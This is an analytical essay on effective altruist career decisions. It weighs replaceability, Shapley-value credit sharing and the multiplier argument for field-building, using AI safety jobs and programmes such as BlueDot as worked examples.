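Longtermists can give a better reply by appealing to uncertainty about whether the danger will end. Someone who puts only a 10% chance on the most favourable case in the table, and 90% on the danger never ending, should value the cut at about 16 centuries. Thorstad's model is therefore a weaker objection to people who are unsure whether the risk will stay high than to people who are sure it will, against whom it is strong.

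It only slightly weakens the second route. A tenth of a century of all human life is still a great deal, and Thorstad accepts that some work may be worth doing for people alive today.

### Tiny chances and doubtful progress

Another objection to the reply from uncertainty is that it lets a tiny chance of an outcome outweigh anything else, if the outcome is valuable enough. A one-in-a-trillion chance of securing 10 quadrillion future lives is worth 10,000 lives in expectation, so an expected-value maximiser would choose it over saving 9,000 people for certain. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many think it shows that such small probabilities deserve less weight.

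Defenders of AI safety can answer that neither the risk nor the whole field's chance of reducing it is tiny. If 5,000 people together cut the risk by one percentage point, each lowers it by an average of 1 in 500,000. Each soldier in an army has a similarly small effect, and people don't usually call the army's work fanatical. This is a good answer as long as the field as a whole has a realistic chance of success.

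People inside the field disagree about that. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one commenter called most current alignment work useless and said the same of most work in any field. This commenter thought people did more good by helping others understand AI and making it easier for companies and nations to coordinate. Another feared that researchers are learning to control today's systems in ways that speed up AI progress but will fail on much more capable ones.

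Extra safety work also does little if developers would solve the problem anyway, or if nobody can solve it. It matters most between those extremes. If the three cases are equally likely, and doubling the effort would remove 3% of the risk in the middle case and none in the other two, it would remove 1% on average. Doubt about tractability therefore lowers the value of the work without making it worthless. 80,000 Hours fairly described its current focus on AI as "taking a bet" that might not pay off.

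### Personal fit and people with experience elsewhere

The first three factors are used to estimate how much good an average extra person would do. 80,000 Hours adds a fourth, personal fit, which is how likely someone is to excel given their skills, connections and motivation. Its scoring allows a hundredfold difference between a very bad fit and an exceptional one, because it thinks the top performers in a field often do 10 to 100 times as much good as the median.

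That is enough to reverse the result in the first table. Suppose an expert on the disease is ten times as effective as the average person working on it, and so saves 200 lives. If she would be a tenth as effective as the average person in AI safety, she would save 80 lives by switching, so she should stay where she is.

A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* asked why someone who has spent a decade feeding homeless people, or someone with experience in public health, should move into AI safety. The commenter had met dozens of people in this position who seemed to be under pressure to work on AI regardless of their skills or interests.

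The reply was that AI safety needs many people who aren't researchers, including managers, recruiters, operations staff and communicators. Its writer agreed that some people shouldn't switch, but thought many capable people rule themselves out because they feel like impostors. The writer knew two doctors with strong public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk. The writer advised adaptable people to consider the move seriously because "we're in an emergency".

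These two successes answer the claim that experience elsewhere is useless in AI safety. They don't show that most experienced people would do more good by moving, because they leave out those who moved and did badly, and what the doctors' old patients lost. By 80,000 Hours' reasoning, the homelessness worker in a rich country might do far more good by moving to global health, even leaving AI aside. The public health expert who already runs an excellent programme in a poor country has much less to gain. Both should compare actual jobs they could get, and how good they would be at them, before leaving their current ones.

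### Todd's advice in 2026

Todd, speaking to Qureshi in May 2026, compared the arrival of advanced AI to an Industrial Revolution happening ten times faster. He still thinks loss of control is probably the most important and neglected risk, but he also wants people to work on concentration of power, engineered pandemics and the legal status of AI systems that might be sentient. Social scientists, lawyers, historians and engineers could all be useful.

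Many organisations surveyed by 80,000 Hours said they lacked operations staff. Todd also sees large gaps in communications and government policy, and would still welcome more technical researchers. He thinks people without a background in AI can move into many of these roles within a couple of months. He suggests they read the essential material, take a BlueDot course, ask people at organisations they like how they could help, and complete a project they can show employers.

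This is encouraging for the manager of a homelessness charity, who already knows how to hire staff and keep to a budget. But someone who gets a job in AI safety within months may not do more good there than in their old job, especially if they were already very good at it.

Todd also suggests that people who stay could donate, correct misconceptions about AI, or help build political support for a pause in case AI systems start to improve themselves too quickly. He told Qureshi that even people committed to global health should think hard about how AI could help or change their work.

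## What a person adds: replaceability and shared credit

In the earlier comparison between a disease and an AI catastrophe, one extra person working on AI saved 800 lives in expectation. But someone who accepts a job isn't always an extra person, because the employer might have hired somebody else. Effective altruists therefore try to estimate counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, puts it as a subtraction:

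counterfactual impact = value of the world with the person − value of the world without them

The EA Forum post *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* warns against picturing a world where one person does nothing and everyone else carries on as before. Other people would change what they do. If a researcher turns down a job, her employer may leave the position empty or hire someone else, who gives up something else to take it.

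### Sophie's two job offers

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same job about as well. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) used it to argue for earning to give. He imagines Sophie, a graduate who could work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country for $50,000 a year, or take a job that pays $150,000 and donate two thirds of it.

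Suppose Sophie would save ten lives a week as a doctor. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she says no, the charity will hire the next applicant, who might save nine. By taking the job, Sophie then saves one extra life a week. Someone else would also take the well-paid job if she turned it down, but that person would probably donate very little, so nearly all of her donations are additional.

MacAskill guessed, conservatively in his view, that a typical graduate would make 40 times as much difference by donating as by working for a charity. Her donations could pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and half the good she would have done as a charity worker would have happened anyway. Replaceability therefore accounts for only a factor of two in 2 × 10 × 2 = 40. The factor of ten depends on her being able to donate to a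 much better charity than she could work for, which is false for someone with a job offer from one of the best charities.

MacAskill says in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex than this. He sets the complications aside because they don't affect his philosophical point, but they can easily affect which job a person should take.

### The chain of replacements

A year earlier, Todd (2012), one of 80,000 Hours' founders, wrote his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, on those complications. He calls the comparison between a person and their immediate replacement the Simple Analysis. It ignores what the replacement would otherwise have done. When the charity hires the next applicant, that applicant leaves another job open, someone else fills it, and so on. Todd calls this the Iteration Effect, and his Sophisticated Analysis counts every step in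 the chain.

Suppose an AI safety organisation offers you a job in which you would do 100 units of good. The runner-up would do 80 in the same job. If you take it, the runner-up would do 30 units elsewhere. If you decline, you would do 40 units in another job.

| | You | Runner-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| You take the job | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| You decline | 40 | 80 | 120 |

Taking the job adds 10 units, not 100. The Simple Analysis also gives the wrong answer, because it leaves out the 30 units that the runner-up does after losing to you. It counts your contribution in the safety job as 100 − 80 = 20 units, which is less than the 40 you would do in the other job, so it implies that you should decline.

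Adding another person to the chain can reverse the decision again. Suppose that if the runner-up got the safety job, a third person would take the runner-up's other job and do 25 units there, instead of 10 somewhere else. The total is then 100 + 30 + 10 = 140 if you accept and 40 + 80 + 25 = 145 if you decline, so declining is better.

The chain of replacements stops when a post stays empty or when someone moves from work that does no good, but nobody making a career decision can follow it that far.

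### Impact above replacement

*Impact above Replacement* proposes a shortcut borrowed from baseball, where statisticians compare a player with the substitute the team would otherwise call up. By this measure, a person's impact is what they do minus what the weakest person who can still get a job in the field would do.

Suppose a field has four equally important jobs, held by people who do 100, 80, 60 and 40 units of work. A newcomer who would do 90 gets one of them, ahead of a rival who would do 80. The rival takes another job in the field, pushing out someone weaker, and eventually the person who does 40 has to leave. The field's total rises from 280 to 330, so the newcomer adds 50 units. On the Simple Analysis, she would add only 10, the difference between her and her rival. To use this in a career decision, you would still have to add whatever the person who left does next and subtract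 what the newcomer would have done otherwise.

The post tests the idea with simulations of people choosing between two fields. In one simulation, the fields had equally talented people, but 1,000 people competed for 100 jobs in the larger field and 100 competed for 10 in the smaller. Calculating everyone's total output favoured the larger field 49% of the time, as expected when neither is better. Comparing each person with their immediate replacement favoured it only 26% of the time, while impact above replacement favoured it 53% of the time. In a small field, the next person down tends to be much worse, which makes each person look harder to replace than they are.

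In the other three simulations, comparing people with their immediate replacements worked about as well as the new measure. The simulations also assume that the best people get the best jobs and that those who don't get one do no good. The post's author gave only a 15% chance that people would do noticeably more good by using impact above replacement. It is also unclear whom to compare a person with. An interpretability researcher could be compared with the weakest person working in interpretability, in AI safety as a whole, or in any job meant to do good, and the answers could be very different.

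Still, the measure is a useful correction for anyone who looks only at the runner-up for a job. It works best where people can move between similar jobs and the number of jobs is fixed.

### 80,000 Hours changes its mind

The number of jobs often isn't fixed. Kuhn points out in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that some firms hire every qualified person they can find, so a new hire doesn't take a job from anyone else. His example is Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried started his career.

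80,000 Hours came to a similar view. Its *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) credits MacAskill with distinguishing "simplistic replaceability" from "correct replaceability", and describes the correct kind as particularly nuanced and complicated. Todd went further in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), apologising for a "misleadingly simple view" that 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented, including the suggestion that a person's direct impact is typically near zero. He feared that this view had discouraged people from taking very useful jobs, including some at 80,000 Hours.

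Todd still thought that people overestimate their impact if they ignore replacements. But nobody knows by how much, and even if the true figure is half the estimate, it may still be large. Taking a job can make a difference because the employer may be unable to find anyone else at the same salary, the best candidate may be far better than the next one, and the person who misses out can do good elsewhere. Todd also warned against using replaceability to excuse harmful work.

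In the example with two applicants, suppose the employer would leave the post empty if you declined. You would do 40 units in your other job and the runner-up would do 30, for a total of 70, so taking the safety job would add 60 units instead of 10. If there is a 30% chance that the post would stay empty, taking the job adds 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 25 units in expectation.

Todd suggests asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you. That is good advice, although someone trying to recruit you has a reason to make the alternative sound bad. When the answer isn't clear, he prefers to focus on how useful the organisation's work is, how well the job fits the person and what career capital it offers. Considering fit already takes some account of replaceability, since people who are unusually good at a job are harder to replace.

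### How much better is the best candidate?

The table below changes only how much the runner-up would do in the safety job.

| Runner-up would do | Total if you accept | Total if you decline | You add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 130 | 135 | −5 |
| 80 | 130 | 120 | 10 |
| 50 | 130 | 90 | 40 |
| 30 | 130 | 70 | 60 |

Declining the job does more good than taking it if the runner-up would do more than 90 units. If the runner-up would do only 30, turning down the job loses as much good as leaving it empty.

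The gap between candidates depends on how talent is spread. Suppose 100 people apply for a job, and the amount of work they would do in it follows a bell curve with an average of 100 units and a standard deviation of 15. On average, the best applicant would do about 138 units and the second best about 132, which is 4% less. If you were the best applicant in the earlier example and the gap were also 4%, the runner-up would do 96 units, and you should decline.

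Now suppose talent is heavy-tailed, so a few people are many times better than the rest. If the logarithm of how much applicants would do follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 would do roughly twelve times as much as the median applicant, and the second best about a quarter less than the best. If the runner-up would do 75 units, taking the job would add 15.

Top performers can be replaceable even if they often do 10 to 100 times as much good as the median, as 80,000 Hours believes, because the employer wouldn't have hired the median applicant instead. *Impact above Replacement* also questions whether the usual evidence for heavy tails, such as incomes and citation counts, measures talent. People cite papers partly because others have cited them, so small differences in ability can become large differences in recognition.

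AI safety employers report that strong candidates are hard to find. According to BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, few people have five years of direct experience, so organisations look for an excellent record on similar projects outside the field. They also want people who have thought seriously about AI risk. Most of these organisations have fewer than 50 staff, and they can't match the salaries at large technology companies. Someone who has the record, has thought seriously about the risks and will accept the lower pay may well be much better than the next applicant.

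*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many of the field's fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. This is evidence that fellows are hard to replace, since the people running a programme with empty places evidently don't think the next applicant is worth a mentor's time. The post also reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but this is little evidence of the same thing on its own, because the best rejected applicant could be almost as good as the last one accepted.

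A fellow who only just gets into such a programme may add little even if they displace nobody, because the organisers have presumably set the admission standard where another fellow is barely worth the cost.

They could also be wrong about whom to reject. Even the best assessments correlate only moderately with job performance, according to the same post. If assessment scores and performance both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, the expected difference in performance between the top two scorers is half what it would be with a perfect assessment.

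None of this evidence measures how much worse the runner-up would have been. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and describes the results as a synthesis of impressions. Fewer of its interviews were about governance, so the evidence is thinner for policy jobs. For *Survey results* (2025), 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI which qualities were hardest to find in applicants. Employers answering such questions may be comparing applicants with an ideal colleague, when the relevant comparison is with the person they would otherwise hire.

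The gap may also be temporary. The same leaders named several courses and fellowships that could prepare people for these jobs, most often BlueDot's courses. If the runner-up would catch up with you after a year in the job, your advantage lasts only that year.

### When everyone claims the whole result

Replaceability reduces the impact a person can claim. People can also claim too much when a result depends on several of them. *Triple counting impact in EA* (Joey, 2018) compares effective altruist organisations with the World Health Organization in the 1990s, when separate teams estimated how many people each disease killed. In one poor country, the deaths attributed to the four leading causes added up to more than the total number of deaths.

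Joey imagines a person who donates $1,000 after dealing with four effective altruist organisations that each spent $500 persuading that person. Each organisation could report raising two dollars for every dollar it spent, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

Suppose a recruiter persuades a graduate to move into AI safety, a funder pays her, a mentor trains her, and her research produces a result worth 100 units. If all four people were necessary, each has a counterfactual impact of 100 units, and their impacts add up to 400 units, four times the value of the result.

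*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* argues that there is no paradox. Removing the recruiter loses 100 units, and so does removing the funder. Removing all four also loses 100, so that is their impact as a group. Each claim is correct, but adding the individual impacts together is a mistake.

People who want claims that do add up can use the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how groups form and share what they gain. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, define it roughly as a person's expected contribution when everyone involved arrives in a random order. For person *i* in a group of *n* people, the formula is:

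share of *i* = sum, over every group *S* that excludes *i*, of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here |*S*| is the number of people in *S*, and *v* is the value that a group would produce. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the people in *S* arrive before *i*. The second bracket is the value *i* then adds.

Four people can arrive in 24 orders. The recruiter comes last in six of them, completing the team and adding 100 units. In the other 18 she adds nothing, because someone is still missing. Her share is therefore 6/24 × 100 = 25, and the funder, the mentor and the researcher get 25 each by the same calculation.

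The shares are unequal when some people are easier to replace. If two mentors are available and the project needs only one, either could leave without changing the result, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. A mentor now completes the team only when they arrive fourth and the other mentor arrives last, which happens in one in every 20 orders. The mentors get 5 units each, while the recruiter, the funder and the researcher get 30 each.

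Sempere lists the properties that only the Shapley value has in combination. The shares add up to the total, people who contribute equally get equal shares, and anyone who never makes a difference gets nothing. The values from two separate steps can also be added together, which Sempere links to the idea that nobody should gain credit by joining early or late.

### A project that both groups should refuse

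Double counting can also lead people to waste resources. Suppose one group would train researchers and another would build the computing facility they need. Each group would have to spend money that could do 60 units of good elsewhere. The result would be worth 100 units, but it requires both groups.

If each group assumes that the other will go ahead, it expects to gain 100 − 60 = 40 units, so both go ahead. Together they spend 120 units to produce 100, and the world is 20 units worse off. With Shapley values, each group's share is 50, which is less than its cost of 60, so both refuse.

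But suppose the training group has already spent its money and can't get it back. The other group can now produce 100 units for 60, so it should go ahead. If it still credits itself with only 50 units, it will refuse and lose a gain of 40. A commenter on Joey's post described a similar case, with two organisations each spending $6 to raise $10, and concluded that donors need to know whether the other organisation will act regardless. A donor who could fund both should compare the total cost with the total result.

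Counterfactual reasoning gives the right answer here too if the groups apply it carefully. If the training group's decision would cause the other group to spend 60 units as well, the training group should subtract those units too. Its net impact is then 100 − 60 − 60 = −20, so it should refuse.

### Sempere and the defenders of counterfactuals

Sempere thinks people should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. In one of his examples, 20 people can either join a project that needs all of them and is worth 100 units, or each do a separate project worth 10. If the other 19 have joined, the last person adds 100 units by joining and 10 by working alone. People who maximise counterfactual impact may therefore all stay in the joint project, though they could produce 200 units separately. Each person's Shapley value in the joint project is only 5 units, so people who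 maximise Shapley value will leave it for the separate projects worth 10.

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* also favours Shapley values when people cooperate. It argues that careless counterfactual reasoning can make effective altruists overcount or undercount their contributions and so choose badly.

In the comments on *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, its author replies to a similar example that people who understand counterfactual impact have a reason to coordinate. Someone who persuades all 20 people to switch adds 100 units. This is correct, but it only helps if someone can persuade them.

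The same author objects that dividing credit can make people reject excellent opportunities. If a project worth $1 billion will fail without one last contribution of $2 from you, and you give yourself a billionth of the credit, you will value your contribution at $1 and refuse. Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the earlier contributions are now fixed, so yours is the only decision left. This reply works, but only because the Shapley value equals the counterfactual impact when there is one person in the calculation.

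Shapley values can also mislead someone whose contribution isn't needed. Suppose either of two foundations would pay for a fellowship worth 30 units, and one of them could instead fund a project worth 10 units that nobody else will support. That foundation's Shapley share of the fellowship is 15 units, so it will choose the fellowship if it maximises its share. If the other foundation has nothing else to fund, the world gets 30 units when it could have had 40.

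Counterfactual impact, including how other people will respond, is therefore the right measure for deciding what to do, because it is the difference your choice makes. The Shapley value is a way to divide the credit for something that people achieved together. It is useful for comparing organisations' records or checking that their combined claims don't exceed what they achieved. Groups that can plan together don't need either measure, because they can compare the total value of each plan.

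The Shapley value is hard to calculate, even when it is used only to divide credit. Ten people can form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, and the formula depends on what each group would have produced. Côté and Steuwer doubt that charity evaluators can get this information when a campaign succeeds only after reaching an unknown tipping point. An AI safety bill may present the same problem, since nobody knows which combinations of advocates would have been enough to pass it.

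The shares also depend on how one counts the people involved. Suppose the funder in the earlier example is actually a donor, a grantmaker and a board, all of whom were necessary. Each of the six people now gets about 17 units, and the funders' combined share rises from 25 units to 50, though nothing about the project has changed.

### How organisations claim credit

A commenter from 80,000 Hours told Joey that it is fairly uncommon for everyone involved to be completely necessary. Joey's example was Fortify Health, a charity whose founders believed it would not have existed without help from the organisation Charity Science. The commenter thought that the founders might have had a similar idea anyway, or done something else useful, and that Charity Science should therefore claim much less than full credit.

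The same commenter said that 80,000 Hours rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of an event or a change in someone's career plans. It usually assumed that the person would have made the same change eventually, and that its advice brought the change forward by six months to four years. For pledges won with partner organisations, Giving What We Can's guidance for 2025 sets a standard credit of $10,000 per new 10% pledge for the work that causes someone to sign.

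Another commenter asked groups working on policy how much credit they deserved for a new policy, and got answers such as "40%". The commenter couldn't tell what these figures meant, and thought it was better to ask when the policy would have passed without the group. Recruiters can similarly ask when someone would have entered the field without them. If a course brings a researcher into AI safety two years early, and she does 10 more units of good a year there than in her old job, the course has added about 20 units. Crediting it with her whole career would greatly overestimate its effect.

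## The multiplier argument for helping others into the work

According to the multiplier argument, getting several other people to do direct work can do more good than doing it oneself. The reasoning is that someone who recruits a researcher into AI safety can claim credit for only part of her career, but that part may be much longer than the time it took to recruit her.

### Wage's two worlds

80,000 Hours published an early version of the argument in April 2012. Matt Wage (2012), in *The haste consideration*, asked how long it would take you, working at nothing else, to convince one person to become an effective altruist at least as good at improving the world as you are. He thought most people could do it in under two years if they were strategic about it. He then compared two worlds:

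- In the first world, you do nothing altruistic for two years, then spend the rest of your life improving the world as much as you can.
- In the second world, you spend those two years convincing one such person, who would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. After that, you do nothing altruistic yourself.

Your recruit is at least as effective as you, so they do at least as much good in the second world as you do in the first. Two years of recruiting are therefore worth at least as much as all the good you would have done afterwards.

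Many people objected that the first world might be better, for example if you went on to convince ten people. Wage replied that your recruit would then do something at least as good, since the recruit is at least as good as you at improving the world. He is right that the conclusion is true by definition.

He drew two lessons from it. The first is that any altruistic project has to compete with influencing other people. The second, the haste consideration, is that resources for improving the world are worth far more if you have them sooner. He thought the next two years of a person's life could plausibly matter more than all the later ones, so starting a career with years of study and no altruistic work has a major drawback.

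### What the stipulation hides

To be "at least as effective" as you, a recruit must match your ability, start as soon as you would have, work for as many years, choose equally good projects and be just as good at recruiting. Wage also assumes that the recruit would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. This excludes people who would have joined a few years later anyway, who are probably the easiest to convince. The recruiter in his example always succeeds, so he leaves out everyone who tries for two years and convinces nobody.

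The second lesson depends heavily on recruits going on to recruit others. Suppose a 22-year-old has 40 working years ahead of her and does one unit of direct work a year. At any point she can take two years off to recruit a new 22-year-old, who will do direct work for 40 years and recruit nobody. Together they do 38 + 40 = 78 units whether she recruits in her first two years or her last two. She loses nothing by waiting unless her recruits would bring in others, or early work is worth more than late work. In AI safety, early work may well be worth more, because research that arrives after dangerous systems could be useless.

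Both of Wage's worlds also have only one person at work after the second year. In practice, the recruiter usually keeps working, so the choice is between one person in the field and two. The second adds as much as the first only if there is enough good work for both.

### Bergal's version

Asya Bergal's version, from March 2026, needs fewer assumptions. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, she compares spending a little time on direct work with spending the same time getting an equally talented friend into direct work for life. If you have 40 working years and spend one of them on your friend, the two of you do 39 + 40 = 79 years of direct work instead of 40. This is what Bergal means by multiplying your impact "by almost a factor of 2". The calculation doesn't assume that your friend recruits anybody.

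Bergal says the argument depends on how good your own direct work would have been and on how tractable it is to convince people as talented as you. She cites surveys and interviews as evidence that convincing them is tractable. She admits that she has no rigorous way to compare the value of direct work with that of convincing others, and she relies on her own intuitions and those of colleagues.

Being an exceptional researcher weakens the argument only if you are exceptional compared with the people you could recruit. Suppose a researcher does ten times as much good a year as her friend would. If she spent a year away from research trying to recruit the friend, she would give up work worth ten of the friend's years, and success would add 40. She should try if she has more than a 25% chance of convincing the friend, and otherwise stay with her research.

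### Counting in years of work

Both versions are special cases of a general formula:

years of work gained = *N* × Δ*p* × *e* × *T*

*N* is the number of people you reach, and Δ*p* is the average change in the probability that each of them does the work. *e* is how much good they do in a year compared with you, and *T* is the number of years they stay. The result is in years of your own work, so you can compare it with the years you give up. In Wage's case, with a 40-year career, one certain recruit who is as effective as you gains 1 × 1 × 1 × 38 = 38 years for the two you spend. You would break even with a 1 in 19 chance of success.

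In practice, a student who spends two years' worth of effort on a university group might reach 60 people and make each of them three percentage points more likely to enter the field. If those who enter are half as effective as she is and stay for eight years, she adds the equivalent of 60 × 0.03 × 0.5 × 8 = 7.2 years of her own work, well over the two she spent. But if she makes them only one percentage point more likely to enter, and they stay for five years, she adds only 1.5 years and would have done more good by doing the work herself. Both sets of numbers are plausible, and nobody running a new group could tell in advance which was closer to the truth.

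The effectiveness term should be net of the good the recruits would have done otherwise. Someone who is half as effective as you in AI safety, but was already doing 0.3 units of good a year in global health, adds only 0.2 units a year. For people who would have joined later anyway, *T* is how many years earlier they joined because of you.

Multiplying averages can also mislead. Suppose an organiser reaches 100 people. Half are as effective as she is, and she makes them two percentage points more likely to join. The other half are a fifth as effective, and she makes them 18 points more likely to join. On average, the people she reaches are 0.6 times as effective as she is and become ten points more likely to join, which suggests she has gained the equivalent of six people like herself. Counting each half separately gives 1 + 1.8 = 2.8. Multiplying averages is likely to overestimate her impact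 wherever the most able people have already made up their minds. It could underestimate her impact if the most able have tempting offers from other industries and need the most persuading.

### The BlueDot Impact estimate

80,000 Hours applies the multiplier argument to BlueDot Impact, which started in 2021. BlueDot had reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them had full-time jobs in AI safety. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of those with jobs only about 10% more likely to join the field, that is equivalent to nearly 100 careers. BlueDot had a team of seven, so each staff member would be responsible for about 14 careers.

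The 10% applies only to the people who got jobs. Across all 7,000 people BlueDot reached, a hundred extra careers would raise the average chance of joining by about 1.4 percentage points, which seems modest. 80,000 Hours assumed the 10% rather than measuring it, so the table below shows the results at 3% and 1%. The last two columns convert careers into years of work under a generous assumption and a harsh one.

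| Share of the 1,000 who joined because of BlueDot | Careers gained | Careers per member of staff | Years gained if recruits match the staff and stay 10 years | Years gained if recruits are half as effective and stay 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 14 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 3% | 30 | 4 | 300 | 75 |
| 1% | 10 | 1.4 | 100 | 25 |

Seven people working for five years put in 35 years of work. BlueDot gains far more than that in every case except the last, where it gains 25 years. On the harsh assumption, it breaks even if the courses made the difference for 1.4% of the people who got jobs.

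BlueDot probably meets that low standard. But 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the estimate leaves out future students, current students who will find jobs later, people who will leave the field, and the work of course facilitators who aren't on staff. The costs have also grown. BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists a team of 20, more than 10,000 people trained and $71 million raised. Money spent on courses could have paid for direct work. At an assumed cost of $200,000 per researcher per year, $10 million would pay for 50 researcher-years.

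BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its graduates get impactful jobs within six months of finishing a course. This figure doesn't show how much difference the courses make, because many people who sign up for a course of 25 to 40 hours on AI safety are already trying to get into the field and might have found such jobs anyway. According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, none of 17 such programmes has published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part.

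Someone thinking of joining BlueDot also needs to know what one more employee would add, which may be far less than the average of 14 careers. In *Thoughts on the meta trap*, Rohin Shah made this point about organisations that promote effective altruism. They usually run several activities and fund the best ones first, so the next dollar goes to the least effective. Giving What We Can claimed at the time that it raised $104 for every dollar it spent, or $6 on its pessimistic assumptions. Shah said he wouldn't be surprised if, on those pessimistic assumptions, an extra dollar of spending raised less than a dollar. He acknowledged that extra activities share fixed costs such as a website, but guessed that this mattered much less.

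### Recruits who are weaker, leave or disagree

If a few people do most of the good in a field, most recruits will be much less effective than the best ones. Imagine a programme that brings in 100 people, of whom 99 are a tenth as effective as its founder and one is ten times as effective. The 99 are together worth 9.9 founders, and the exceptional one is worth 10. A small programme might run for years without finding such a person, so its results will depend heavily on luck. Discouraging one very able person from joining the field can also outweigh the benefit of recruiting dozens of average ones.

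Recruits may also leave. If a tenth of them drop out every year, the average recruit stays for about ten years, not 40. Brian Tomasik, in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, points out that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change over the next decade, and advises altruists to discount their own future years for the risk of losing interest. The recruiter may lose interest too, but this only partly offsets the discount on recruits' years, because the years she gives up are the next few, when she is most likely to still be committed.

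Ryan Carey raised another problem nine years after Wage's post, in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*. Recruits may at first do what you think is most useful, but if your views change, theirs may not. He had seen this in effective altruism. The movement told its members that their role was to help answer a question, not to adopt a fixed ideology, but many still complained when its leaders changed priorities.

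A commenter replied with an example. In 2015 you can spend a year working on cause P or a year recruiting people, and you expect the recruiting to produce two years of work as good as yours. By 2020 you have moved to cause Q, which you now think is ten times as valuable, but only 25% of your recruits have followed you. Your recruiting has therefore produced six months of work on Q, which is worth five years on P. It did five times as much good as a year of direct work on P, instead of the twice as much you expected.

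The commenter ignored the recruits who stayed with P, whose year and a half of work there brings the total to 6.5 years' worth. Even if nobody had followed you to Q, recruiting would have produced the two years of work on P that you expected. So in this example, recruiting does at least as much good as direct work on P, however few recruits move to Q. Fixed priorities are more dangerous if P turns out to be harmful, because the recruits may carry on after you have stopped.

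Carey accepted much of this reply and edited his post to say that the problem doesn't count against the haste consideration as such. But he still thought recruiting was a poor way to deal with uncertainty, because recruits change their views only a little, and recruiting entrenches the recruiter's own ideas and takes time away from thinking. This is a better objection than his original one because it adds a third option, study. If a year of study in 2015 would have led you to Q one year sooner, it would have replaced a year on P with a year on Q. That gain is worth nine years of work on P, more than the 6.5 from recruiting.

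Besides arguing that movements eventually stop growing, Carey warned that recruiting gets harder for each person as they go on. Your best friends are easier to convince than your other friends, who are easier to convince than friends of friends. The people who did the most good in the movement because of him, or alongside him, were mainly a couple of his best friends from high school and some friends from a local group for readers of the discussion site LessWrong. His later recruiting achieved less than his direct work. He guessed that some students should perhaps spend a month recruiting and others a year, and that top students might do better to prepare for a distinguished career. This is close to the opposite of Wage's advice about study.

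### Is it a pyramid scheme?

In a comment on Wage's post, which Tomasik quotes, Toby Ord answered the charge that a movement that recruits people to recruit more people resembles a pyramid scheme. In a pyramid scheme, people at each level take money from the level below, and because the population is finite, the people at the bottom eventually have nobody to take money from. Ord pointed out that effective altruists who recruit others gain no such private benefit. He compared them to the founders of Google, who would have been foolish to spend all their time writing code when they could hire programmers, and then hire people to do the hiring.

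He is right that this isn't a fraud on the recruits, since field-builders' salaries come from philanthropists and not from the people they recruit. The comparison with Google is also good, but it points to a weakness. Google could tell whether its hiring was working because customers used the search engine. A movement that aims to prevent a catastrophe has no customers, so it could grow for years without learning whether its members are doing anything useful.

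Ord also thought that an organisation wouldn't keep growing if it only recruited, even if it promised to start the real work later. People are more willing to join one that spends a large part of its time, perhaps half, on the work itself.

A simple model shows why putting off direct work is tempting. Suppose one person recruiting full time brings in one more person every two years, and every recruit does the same. After 16 years there are 256 people. If they all switch to direct work for the next four years, they do 1,024 years of direct work in total. If everyone instead spends half their time on direct work from the start, the group doubles every four years and does 62 years of direct work over the same 20 years, compared with 20 for one person working alone.

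The first plan looks far better, but it produces no work on the problem until year 16. If the problem becomes unsolvable at the end of year 15, the growth-only group will have achieved nothing, while the half-and-half group will have done 26 years of work. The model also assumes that growth never slows and that 256 people who have only ever recruited can immediately become competent researchers.

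### The meta trap

Peter Wildeford (2015) warned in *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it* that too much meta work, or field-building, could leave effective altruism very good at expanding itself without helping anyone.

Wildeford described a donor who pays someone to find volunteer mentors. The mentors advise new student groups, the groups bring students into effective altruism, and the graduates donate to good charities. Each step is meant to add leverage, but each can fail. For example, the mentors might give worse advice than the paid organiser would have given directly, or the groups might never get going. He didn't think such plans were silly, and he had funded a version of this one.

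If the plan has five steps that each double the impact and have a 70% chance of working, it succeeds only 17% of the time. Its expected impact is still 0.17 × 32, or about 5.4 times that of giving to the charities directly. An extra step is therefore worthwhile in expectation if its leverage multiplied by its chance of success is more than one. The risk of failure alone is not a strong objection for someone who is risk-neutral.

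Errors are a more serious problem. Shah points out that if each organisation in a chain overestimates its impact, the one at the top will overestimate its own enormously. If the figure for each of the five steps is 50% too high, the estimate for the whole plan is 7.6 times too high. A plan that seemed to do 5.4 times as much good as direct giving would then do only 0.7 times as much. Badly chosen measures of success can have the same effect. Shah imagines a team that wants large student groups, which hand out free food to get more students to sign a pledge. The students soon forget they signed it, so few of them donate even though every measure has improved.

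Wildeford's other worry was that the chain might never reach any direct work. He had once joked about a "Club Club" whose only purpose was to keep itself going, with meetings about how to advertise the club and recruit more members. Effective altruism would be much the same if student groups told their members that the best thing they could do was start more student groups. Shah doubted that this would happen, because someone at the end of each chain would have to abandon their original purpose. He thought it more likely that the direct work at the end would be much smaller than people expected.

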